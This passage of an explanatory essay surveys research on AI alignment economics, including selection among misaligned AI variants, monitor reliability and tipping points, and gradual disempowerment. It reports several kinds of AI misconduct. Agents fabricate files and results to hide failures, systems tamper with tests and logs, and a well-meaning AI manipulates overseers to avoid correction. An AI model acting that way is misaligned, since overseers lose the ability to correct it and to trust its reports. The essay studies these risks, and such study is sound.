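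Ely and Szentes's main result is that the same thing happens even if buyers can monitor machines almost perfectly. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. A well-designed machine can produce any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, so buyers accept every reading in that range. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the range about one time in eight. If buyers scrap its copies whenever that happens, its line dies out. But a machine that makes 1.001 copies gains 0.1 percent a round and exceeds the range only about 0.005 percent of the time, so it spreads. Once it is the normal machine, one that makes slightly more copies can spread in the same way.

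Boudry and Friederich wrote that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ely and Szentes model a similar build-up in machines that are faulty but not deceptive. But they assume that people cannot modify the software, so their model has no developers who could replace a drifting population with a clean copy.

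The result also depends on buyers never penalising a reading that a good machine could have produced. With the errors in this example, a stricter regulator could stop slightly greedier machines from spreading by scrapping a machine's copies whenever its reading was more than 0.09, rather than 0.1, above the number a good machine makes. About one good machine in 200 would lose its copies, so good machines would have to make slightly more than one copy each to replace the losses.

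### How large the sanction has to be

Mohseni gives a condition for when people can restrain selection. A misaligned variant is a version of an AI system that keeps for its own goal what an aligned version would leave to people. A sanction is any loss imposed on such a variant, for example when a developer retires it, a court confiscates its assets or its customers leave. The breeding Boudry and Friederich describe therefore counts as one.

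If variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, misaligned ones spread when

probability of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose aligned variants leave people a share of 0.1, and a misaligned variant that keeps this share loses half its resources if detected. With 80 percent detection, its expected loss is 0.4, four times what it gains, so misaligned variants die out. They spread if the detection rate is below 20 percent, because the expected loss is then smaller than the gain.

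This assumes that the detection rate stays fixed, as it might if the monitors are independent of the AI systems they watch. If the monitors come from the same AI population, some of them will be misaligned too, and in Mohseni's model those monitors detect nothing. With a detection rate of 80 percent when all monitors are aligned, the rate falls to 40 percent once half the population is misaligned. The expected sanction is then 0.2, which is still enough. But when 75 percent are misaligned, the detection rate is only 20 percent and the expected sanction exactly cancels the gain from cheating. Beyond that point, each new misaligned variant weakens the monitoring further, and misaligned variants take over. This tipping point is at

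1 − share left to people / (detection rate with aligned monitors × fraction removed).

| Detection rate when all monitors are aligned | Expected sanction at that rate | Misaligned fraction at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 33% |
| 20% or less | 0.10 or less | none: misaligned variants spread from the start |

A larger surplus is harder to protect. If aligned agents left people a share of 0.4, as the household's agent does, detecting 80 percent of cheating would not be enough when the monitors come from the same population. People would have to detect more of it or take more than half of a cheater's resources. Small amounts of cheating may also be hard to deter. An agent that leaves 0.09 instead of 0.1 gains only a little, so a small expected sanction would deter it, but Ely and Szentes's result suggests that the chance of detection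 may be too low to provide even that.

Boudry argues that sanctions are working so far, because AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and newer models score better on alignment tests. Whether this continues depends on how well people can detect misalignment in more capable systems. Mohseni simulated a population of AI systems moving along the earlier bargaining model's path from dependent to independent AI. At the start, 80 percent of the systems have an alignment of at least 0.99. If the mix of more and less aligned systems never changes, people fall below their pre-AI payoff 75 percent of the way along the path. This happens at 68 percent with slow selection among the systems and at 29 percent with fast selection.

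These figures rely on a pessimistic assumption that monitoring gets much worse as AI systems become more capable. In the simulation, even if every AI system were a well-aligned monitor, detection would fall from about 82 percent at a capability of 1 to under 1 percent at 1,000. If evaluations kept up with capability, people would stay above their pre-AI payoff for longer. Nobody knows how fast detection will decline in practice, or whether it will decline at all.

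### Why one generous AI is not enough

Mohseni argues that a single AI that cared deeply about people could not provide for them for long if the other AIs did not, because care for people is a public good among AI systems. When one AI gives people something, every other AI that cares about them benefits without giving anything itself. Similarly, if one of two brothers pays for their father's care, the other may feel less need to contribute.

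Suppose two AIs each start with half of all resources and a capability of 10, and resources in human hands are ten times as productive as before AI. The first AI has an alignment of 0.9 and a target of about 0.22 for people's share of resources. The second has an alignment of 0.6 and a target of 0.04. The first gives people the full 0.22, so the second gives nothing and grows faster. Once the first AI holds less than 0.22 of all resources, it gives away everything it gets and stops growing. People's share then falls along with the first AI's until it reaches 0.04, when the second AI starts to contribute. At that point people's payoff is about 0.33, roughly half of what it was before AI.

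Mohseni proves a general version of this. If any AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would have to be, people's share eventually falls to the break-even level or below. If all the AIs are equally aligned, they can each give people the same fraction, and people's share doesn't have to fall.

The AIs in this model decide what to give one period at a time. A more far-sighted AI might save while competing and give later, as in the strategy-stealing argument, and then it would not fall behind. But people would have to wait for most of the surplus and trust the AI to hand it over eventually. An AI could also offer to give more only if the other AI did the same, which the model does not allow.

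### AI agents with a shortage of energy

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) describes 24 small simulated worlds used to study how AI agents behave when resources are scarce. Each world had six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little more each time it called the model, and dropped out when it reached zero. Each day brought only three cybersecurity tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give energy away. Most were told to survive, but the researchers did not tell them how to trade, share or compete.

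In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy, including 18 loans that the borrower began to return within a day. Of the 34 transfers to agents with too little energy to cover the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. But in two worlds, no agent transferred anything. In an earlier trial with no tasks that earned energy, the agents talked and voted but gave one another nothing.

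In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. Some candidates offered tasks in return for votes. One of them won, gave the tasks to others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Leaders who assigned tasks gave themselves more work than elected leaders received when tasks were assigned at random, and the agents became more unequal. But there were fewer days when no one got work, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter. In four further worlds, where running out of energy had no consequences, agents almost stopped making transfers but still competed for tasks.

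The experiment shows that these models can trade, lend and bargain over power without a script, but it provides very little evidence about long-run selection. Although agents could drop out, nobody copied or altered the survivors. The agents in a world also started out identical, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Their generosity probably came from how developers had trained the models. No human was owed a share of the energy, so the agents never had to choose between giving people their share and growing. A better test would repeatedly copy the agents that ended up with the most energy, with small changes, and measure whether later generations still handed over what they owed.

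### Cooperation that may leave people out

Selection could also make AI systems more cooperative. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this case in a December 2025 talk at the second post-AGI workshop, published in January 2026 as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps many kinds alive. He also argues that human kindness came from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. On this view, friendship helps people cooperate, and anger makes them punish cheats. AI systems under similar pressure might develop similar values.

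Millidge lists conditions for cooperation between agents. They need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and memories long enough for reputations to matter. They also need limited computing power, so that they follow rules such as "don't steal" instead of calculating each time whether stealing would benefit them. AI systems could fail to meet several of these conditions. Some may become far more powerful than others, two AIs with single-minded goals may have little to trade, and separate AIs may merge into one instead of cooperating.

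In other respects, AI systems may cooperate better than people do. They could remember every broken promise and perhaps read one another's internal states, which would make cheating very hard to hide and so raise the detection rate in Mohseni's condition. Millidge also expects a well-aligned majority to band together against an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, which fits the tipping-point model as long as the majority is large enough.

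But AI systems that police one another would be protecting their own arrangements, which might not include people. One commenter on the talk could imagine a society of machines with trust, coalitions and even something like affection, but saw no good reason to be confident that it would include humans. The commenter added that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Someone who appears to be Millidge replied, accepting that cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans" and need not produce values that people would call good.

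Another commenter distinguished caring about friends from finding friendship useful. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful to it will stop when that changes. People are especially vulnerable to this because they would have less and less to offer in return. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so people can take part in the AI society, but he says he has no good answers yet.

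## Whether people can still set and change the goals

Even if AI agents stayed loyal and people kept all their property, people could lose control of the goals. An agent has to receive a person's instruction, often pass it on to other agents that do part of the work, and return a result the person can judge. If any of these steps fails, people could keep giving instructions that no longer determine what the agents do.

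### Following one instruction

The household with a stake in a data centre told its agent to stay out of weapons companies, so the agent has to decide what counts as one. A missile maker clearly does, but a firm that makes motors for both delivery drones and military ones might not, and the mother never said. The agent could ask her, but thousands of such questions come up, and she kept her instructions short to avoid having to answer them, so the agent settles most of them itself. If it is also trying to earn as much as possible, it has a reason to choose the more profitable answer.

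The agent then hires a second agent to pick investments, and that agent needs a rule it can apply to every company on the market. Suppose the rule excludes companies that get more than 5 percent of revenue from weapons. It would exclude a small firm with revenue of 100 and weapons sales of 6, but allow a conglomerate with revenue of 1,000 and weapons sales of 40, which sells nearly seven times as much weaponry. The second agent buys shares in the conglomerate, so the family now owns part of the larger arms seller even though the agent followed its rule exactly.

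Instructions can also get lost between agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes a 2025 study of why teams of AI agents fail, in which researchers annotated 1,600 records from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an agent may not pass on information that another needs, or may not ask for information it needs itself. An agent that lends out the fund's spare cash might never learn that the family objects to weapons.

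The mother can see that 40 units arrived in her account, but she can't easily check whether her money stayed out of weapons, because she would have to know what thousands of companies sell. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns of a similar problem with AI agents that do safety research, where people often have no clear way to test whether an answer is good. Training pushes agents toward work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The same would happen with the household's investments if the mother corrected only the mistakes she noticed.

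She knows about the rest only from a monthly report that the agent writes about its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents hid their failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't reach or making up files. An agent's written reasoning also doesn't always match what drove its actions. Someone could compare the report with the raw record of what the agent did, but for a busy agent, another AI would probably have to do it.

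Developers often try to keep people in control by having agents ask for permission. Suppose the household's agent uses ten others, and each asks for 20 approvals a day. At two minutes per approval, the mother would spend almost seven hours a day on them. She would probably start approving requests without reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and notes that it can happen unnoticed, long before anything breaks.

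Training could further weaken human review of agents' plans. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that a tired person will accept quickly. People would then review the plans even less carefully, and agents would learn even less from the approvals about what people want. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but have not measured it.

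### When instructions get old

Agents could follow people's original instructions for decades, and people could still lose goal control.

Suppose the mother wrote "keep the family secure" when her main worries were burglary and medical bills. Twenty years later, her son wants to start a theatre with his share of the savings. The agent refuses to release the money because a theatre would probably fail and leave the family less secure. If the mother can tell the agent that she now cares more about her son's freedom, the old instruction does little harm. But she may have died, or the agent may have committed the savings to fifty-year contracts, or hundreds of other agents may have made plans that depend on the old wording. The agent then keeps following an instruction that nobody in the family would give today.

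The agent could try to work out what the mother would want now, but the family would then depend on its opinion of her wishes, as in the debate about deference and competitiveness.

Instructions that are very easy to change are dangerous too. A fraudster who convinced the agent that he was the mother could redirect everything the family owns. Important changes could reasonably be slow, or require two relatives to agree, as long as the family can still make them. Children who grow up under the arrangement would also need some way to change instructions they had no part in giving.

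A family could test its control by occasionally changing a minor instruction and checking whether the fund's holdings change. If they don't, the family has found the problem while little is at stake.

### Automated firms and economies nobody understands

Before AI agents were capable enough to run much of an economy, two AI researchers described how a whole economy could escape its owners' control. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined companies adopting software that makes business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading materials, property, construction and utilities with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

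The firms sell people many goods at very low prices. This also protects them in competition cases, because courts look for harm to consumers and nobody can show any. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

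Critch tells this story in three ways. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more of the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way because competitive pressure drives them, whoever takes the individual steps. Critch therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough, and that people would also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

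Even loyal AI managers might not prevent this. They could warn their boards about the water shortage and spend some of the profits on solving it, but a board might have told its AI manager to stop consulting the board, because meetings slow the company down and its rivals have given them up. Each AI would then be doing what its owners asked, and the owners would lose control unless they could all agree to slow down. Participants in the strategy-stealing debate also disagreed about whether AI negotiators could secure such an agreement.

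Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, argued that owners might also lose track because the economy could become too complicated for them. He imagined AI systems that design and run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and handle complicated lawsuits. They would have seen far more data about their fields than any person. Today, somebody who brings AI into a new field usually has to learn how that field works, but AI could take over this job as well.

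People would then judge AI systems mainly by results, doing what a system suggested and rewarding it if they liked the outcome. They would leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems. Christiano does not think this is bad in itself, and in his optimistic futures good AI systems keep bad ones in check. He has no idea how an Amazon warehouse works today and trusts that somebody had good reasons for how it runs, but in this future there might no longer be any person who understands it.

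Christiano worries that a system trained on measured results can succeed by interfering with the measurements. It might flatter the people who judge it, write code that fools their tests or alter the logs they will check later. If people catch this and punish it, the system may learn to behave well or to misbehave only where they won't notice. Christiano said he did not know which it would learn. He expected that if the problem was real, experiments would probably show it clearly before it caused a disaster.

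The tests in which agents made up files to hide their failures are a small piece of such evidence, although they don't show that punishment taught the agents to hide them. Nothing like Critch's production web exists yet. The companies researchers have studied are at a much earlier stage, in which people supervise work they used to do themselves.

### What happens to people who supervise AI

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in manufacturing, retail, health care and life sciences, and finance, insurance and real estate. They interviewed the people who built the companies' AI tools and the managers and workers on the teams that used them. The companies wanted AI to do particular tasks rather than whole jobs. Employees who used to do those tasks now supervised them. For example, doctors in one hospital network tried a tool that drafted replies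 to patients for them to edit.

Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on how much skill people needed. Some tools were meant to let beginners do work that used to take experience, while others required supervisors who knew at least as much as before. They conclude that employers have a lot of choice over which happens. They add that supervising machines can be interesting and well paid, as in nuclear power stations, or tedious and badly paid, as it is for many people who tend factory equipment. Interviews like theirs can show how jobs are changing, but not how many errors the new supervisors miss.

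Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that supervising AI weakens the skills supervisors need. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare cases that are hardest.

They base this on other researchers' studies and ran no experiment of their own. In one, experienced programmers trusted a coding agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings are weak evidence about people who would oversee agents for years.

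A common objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can judge a search result before they use it, whereas an agent acts while its supervisor is still trying to follow a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Their remedies include having supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's, planting errors to see who catches them, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output approve it. These last two would be difficult in a power-sharing arrangement. People without jobs would get little practice at the work, and if everyone lived on the surplus, everyone would benefit from letting agents keep earning. A society could still pay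 some people to stay in practice, as countries pay reserve soldiers.

To set goals for AI, people also need goals of their own, and AI can influence those. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for ones in which users left moral judgements, or decisions that depended on their own values, to Claude. In a sample that humans also rated, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

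Severe problems were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for the exact words of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

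This difference between subjects matters for a power-sharing arrangement because people would hand the technical work to AI and keep the decisions about what is worth wanting. Those decisions are closer to the conversations in which the researchers found the most problems.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users chose to rate. Moderate or severe problems appeared to become more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because the mix of people leaving ratings changed. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with these problems more often than to the average conversation. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore encourage these problems without meaning to.

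Most of these figures describe what a conversation could lead to, but the researchers also found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018 percent. They consider both percentages underestimates, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

### Why an AI that means well may resist correction

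If people notice that they gave the wrong instruction and try to change it, even an AI that cares about them might resist. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI that is certain that human welfare is the right goal and that it is pursuing it well. It would never wipe people out, since that would destroy what it values. But it expects human welfare to suffer whenever people overrule it for bad reasons, such as political pressure or fear of being sued, so it has a reason to make them less likely to do so, for instance by influencing the people in charge or making itself indispensable. In the extreme case, people keep the right to stop the AI but never use it.

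An AI that aims to promote welfare could still manipulate the people who oversee it, because usually only a few people have the power to intervene. Suppose 1,000 officials oversee an AI that adds up the welfare of eight billion equally happy people. Even if manipulating the officials destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in eight million. If the AI estimates that preventing interference would raise the total by more than that, manipulating the officials serves its goal.

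Clark accepts that this reasoning fails under some views of welfare. If living under an unaccountable power is bad for people, manipulating the officials harms all eight billion people. The argument also fails if the AI treats people's autonomy as something it must never violate.

The most useful exception for developers is probably an AI that expects overseers to catch its mistakes and would therefore want them to stay alert and independent. Clark acknowledges that people dispute how many real systems would be as confident in themselves as the argument requires. He also shows only that such a system would have an incentive to weaken oversight, not that the incentive would be strong enough to act on.

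Mohseni calculates how much an AI would need to care about people to accept correction. In this version of the bargaining model, people value control as well as consumption, and no amount of consumption can make up for losing all control. The AI has all the bargaining power, so it decides how much control people get. They end up better off than before AI only if

alignment ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

Here ρ is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, g is the value of the AI's goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the weight people put on control. Giving people full control reduces the value of the AI's goal by ρg on average, and the AI multiplies this loss by 1 − alignment. Full control also raises people's payoff by c, and the AI multiplies this gain by its alignment. The AI allows full control only if the multiplied gain is at least as large as the multiplied loss, and rearranging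 this condition gives the bound.

If g is 1 and c is 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5 when the chance of correction is 0.5, and about 0.64 when the chance is 0.9. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, because the AI has more to lose when overseers correct it more often. If people gave control a weight (c) of only 0.3, the requirement at a 0.9 chance of correction would rise to 0.75, because an AI that wanted to please them would have less reason to let them correct it.

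If the chance of correction is 5 percent and c is again 0.5, the requirement is only about 0.09. An AI that accepts a right of correction people rarely use may therefore not accept one they use often. A family that has overruled its agent twice in ten years knows little about how the agent would respond to being overruled every week.

The bound is encouraging in that it does not rise with capability, unlike the alignment that an AI with insatiable goals needs to share resources. With c at 0.5, the bound never exceeds two thirds. The model treats every correction as a loss to the AI's goal, which is close to Clark's assumption that the AI is sure of itself. An AI that expected some corrections to help would accept them at a lower level of alignment.

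### Whether AI advisers could help people take charge

People may control less of today's economy than this discussion suggests. Few people with a pension know which companies it owns, and most understand warehouses no better than Christiano does. AI advisers could make them better informed than ever. The mother could ask a second AI agent to read the accounts of every company in her fund, list those that sell weapons and explain what it would cost to drop them. Few families could afford to hire human analysts to do this.

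People would not need to understand everything AI agents do to judge the results. A patient can judge an operation by whether she can walk afterwards, without knowing any surgery. People would need an adviser mainly for results they can't see for themselves, such as the condition of a distant river.

Auditing shows how much AI could help. Armstrong and Shah note that auditors who work by hand check only a sample of an organisation's records, while those who use AI can look for anomalies in every record. If ten of a company's 10,000 records are false, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding any of them. An AI that reads all 10,000 and recognises each false record half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one.

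That calculation assumes the AI's mistakes are independent. If the AI auditor is a copy of the system that wrote the records, it might accept all ten false ones for the same reason. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that this kind of failure can look like success to a human operator, who sees several agents check the work and confidently agree. The mother's second agent would therefore be most useful if it came from a different developer and had different training.

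The adviser would also have to tell her things she doesn't want to hear. Early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that people like AI systems less when those systems discourage overreliance on AI. A family free to choose any adviser might pick one that agrees with its first agent and makes everyone feel well informed. To avoid this, the family could pay the adviser for each real error it finds in the first agent's work and deduct money for each false alarm. The family could also plant a few errors and replace an adviser that missed them.

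## Why institutions serve people, and what changes when they no longer need them

Even with the best adviser, the household also depends on institutions that no single family controls. It needs shops that stock what it wants, courts that will defend its stake in the data centre, and a government that responds when thousands of such families complain. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well today mainly because they need people's work to function. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for what could happen as that dependence ends.

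Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, to mean how far an institution gives people what they want. People maintain some of this alignment explicitly, by voting out governments, boycotting companies and going on strike. The rest is implicit, because an institution that needs people's work and judgement has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably willing. They suspect that the implicit part matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

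Explicit controls such as strikes and boycotts also rely on the implicit control people have because institutions need their work. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the shoppers have money, which most of them earn by working. In an automated economy, people could keep their legal rights to strike and boycott but achieve nothing by using them.

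### Economies, cultures and states

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and workers' pay has made up roughly 60 percent for more than a century. The economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches a customer because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to be paid. The customer can pay them because she also has a job. If AI takes over the jobs, she may no longer have money to spend, and companies will serve whoever does.

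Competition pushes companies to automate even if nobody wants this outcome, as in Critch's story of the production web. Employers can copy an AI worker but need years to train a person, and they owe a person a minimum wage, a safe workplace and social security contributions. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which gives companies another reason to buy the AI.

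Culture depends less obviously on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and art as competing to spread from person to person. Plenty of harmful ideas have spread this way, but a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems also write, recommend and pass on ideas, a belief could keep spreading while the people who held it declined.

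Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can thrive without human interest. The historical protection was also slow and unreliable, since harmful customs have lasted for centuries. The argument about culture therefore seems more speculative than the one about the economy.

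A culture could also lose influence while appearing healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art might similarly flourish while AI systems produced most news, advice and entertainment.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. Governments had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while it overthrows the government. Automated police and weapons would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance could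 stop a protest before it grew. Rivalry between states gives even a well-meaning government a reason to automate its forces.

Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would then be electing people who no longer made most of the decisions.

Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, since slave owners needed the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property and committed genocide while depending on human labour. They claim only that this dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

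### How one loss leads to another

These three systems can keep one another in check, as when a government regulates companies or a popular movement changes the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence they have on one another can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and they would have more money to do so as AI replaced workers.

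Using one system to fix another can also create problems in the first. Suppose families lose their wages and vote for a generous payment funded by AI profits. The payment solves their money problem, but they now depend on the government for their income, which gives it leverage over them, and they have lost the leverage they had when it relied on them for revenue.

Protecting culture raises the same difficulty. If a government shields people from manipulative AI media, its officials gain power over what people read. Letting citizens make more decisions directly, for instance by referendum, leaves the state more vulnerable to whatever the media have led them to believe.

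These examples show how the controls could fail together, but a control that still works can also support the others. A government that still answers to voters can tax AI companies, and independent newspapers can expose officials who stop answering to voters. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly each system changes, and nobody has measured that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, AI's share of output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex legislation is becoming.

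### A government that lives on AI

The clearest of these links is taxation. Suppose a government raises 100 units a year, 80 of them from taxes on people's work. If it governs so badly that people emigrate, strike or hide their income, and revenue from those taxes falls by a tenth, it loses 8 units. Now suppose AI companies pay 95 of the 100 units and working people pay 5. The same reaction costs the government only half a unit, a sixteenth as much, so it can more easily ignore its citizens. It also has less to gain from schools and hospitals, which used to recover part of their cost by making workers more productive.

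A government could not avoid this by taxing the remaining workers more heavily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of output that labour taxes can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of output when capital earns 40 percent of income. It falls to about 9 percent when capital earns 90 percent, and to about 1 percent when capital earns 99 percent.

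In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI can do people's work, companies and governments will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as some governments did when they could live on oil revenue. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace each higher layer, which they call "pyramid replacement". They focus on powerful people who no longer need everyone else, while Kulveit and colleagues also consider that AI systems could gain influence at the expense of all humans, including the powerful.

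Drago and Laine recommend preventing AI disasters without centralising control, spreading AI tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions. The tools could keep people needed for longer. But once AI does nearly all the work, the tools would no longer protect people, who would have to rely on the institutions they had already strengthened.

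### What oil money did to governments

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its revenue from abroad, as payment for something like oil that few of its citizens help to produce. Such states are the closest available test of the fiscal argument. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is most democratic. After allowing for income, religion, earlier government and several other factors, it found that a country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

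Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the argument well, because farming employs many people and most of the money it earns goes to private producers, whereas mines and oil fields employ few people and pay the state.

The effect was also larger in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. After five years, a country with an income of $800 per person would lose 0.93 points, and one with $8,000 per person only 0.16. He saw no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

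Ross then tested why oil might have this effect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, and including these taxes in the calculation reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Government and military spending accounted for smaller parts of oil's effect. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, so it can hardly explain governments that last for decades. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

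Oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many ways that such comparisons can miss. When Ross addressed this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made a similar comparison in 2011 with data going back to 1800 and found no curse. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

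Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries can't be used to study oil's effects, since no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had not compared the 53 countries with others. Many oil states had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

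A few foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept terms that gave governments more. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy only once the money reached the government.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is general even after 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and Smith and Waldner think oil may have helped new democracies survive in some regions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), concluded that most published studies fit the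 idea of a curse but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works.

*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Caselli and Tesei studied what happened when the price of a country's main export changed, a change that the country's own politics rarely causes. Higher prices had no effect on democracies, made moderately autocratic governments more autocratic, and had almost no effect on deeply entrenched dictatorships.

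### How far the comparison carries

Norway, the usual counterexample, shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money and remain a democracy. But in Ross's figures for 1995, Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of output, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Most of Norway's economy still ran on the work of Norwegians, who paid taxes, staffed the ministries and served in the army. No democracy has yet had to survive when its citizens' work, taxes and military service were all unnecessary.

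Caselli and Tesei's explanation of Norway also suggests that its example may not carry over to full automation. In their model, a ruler can spend part of the country's resource income on staying in power, by buying votes, intimidating journalists or suppressing opponents. More income makes power more valuable, which gives the ruler more reason to protect it. Politicians who can expect a good career after losing an election have less reason to cling to office. In a fully automated economy, however, a defeated minister would find no better job than anyone else, and holding office might be one of the few remaining ways to gain wealth or influence.

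In other respects, the comparison with oil is too pessimistic. Many oil states had weak institutions before the oil money arrived, whereas several leading AI countries are old democracies. Oil fields are also in one place and controlled by one government, but ownership of AI companies could be spread across millions of households. Taxes on those households' investment income could then replace taxes on their wages.

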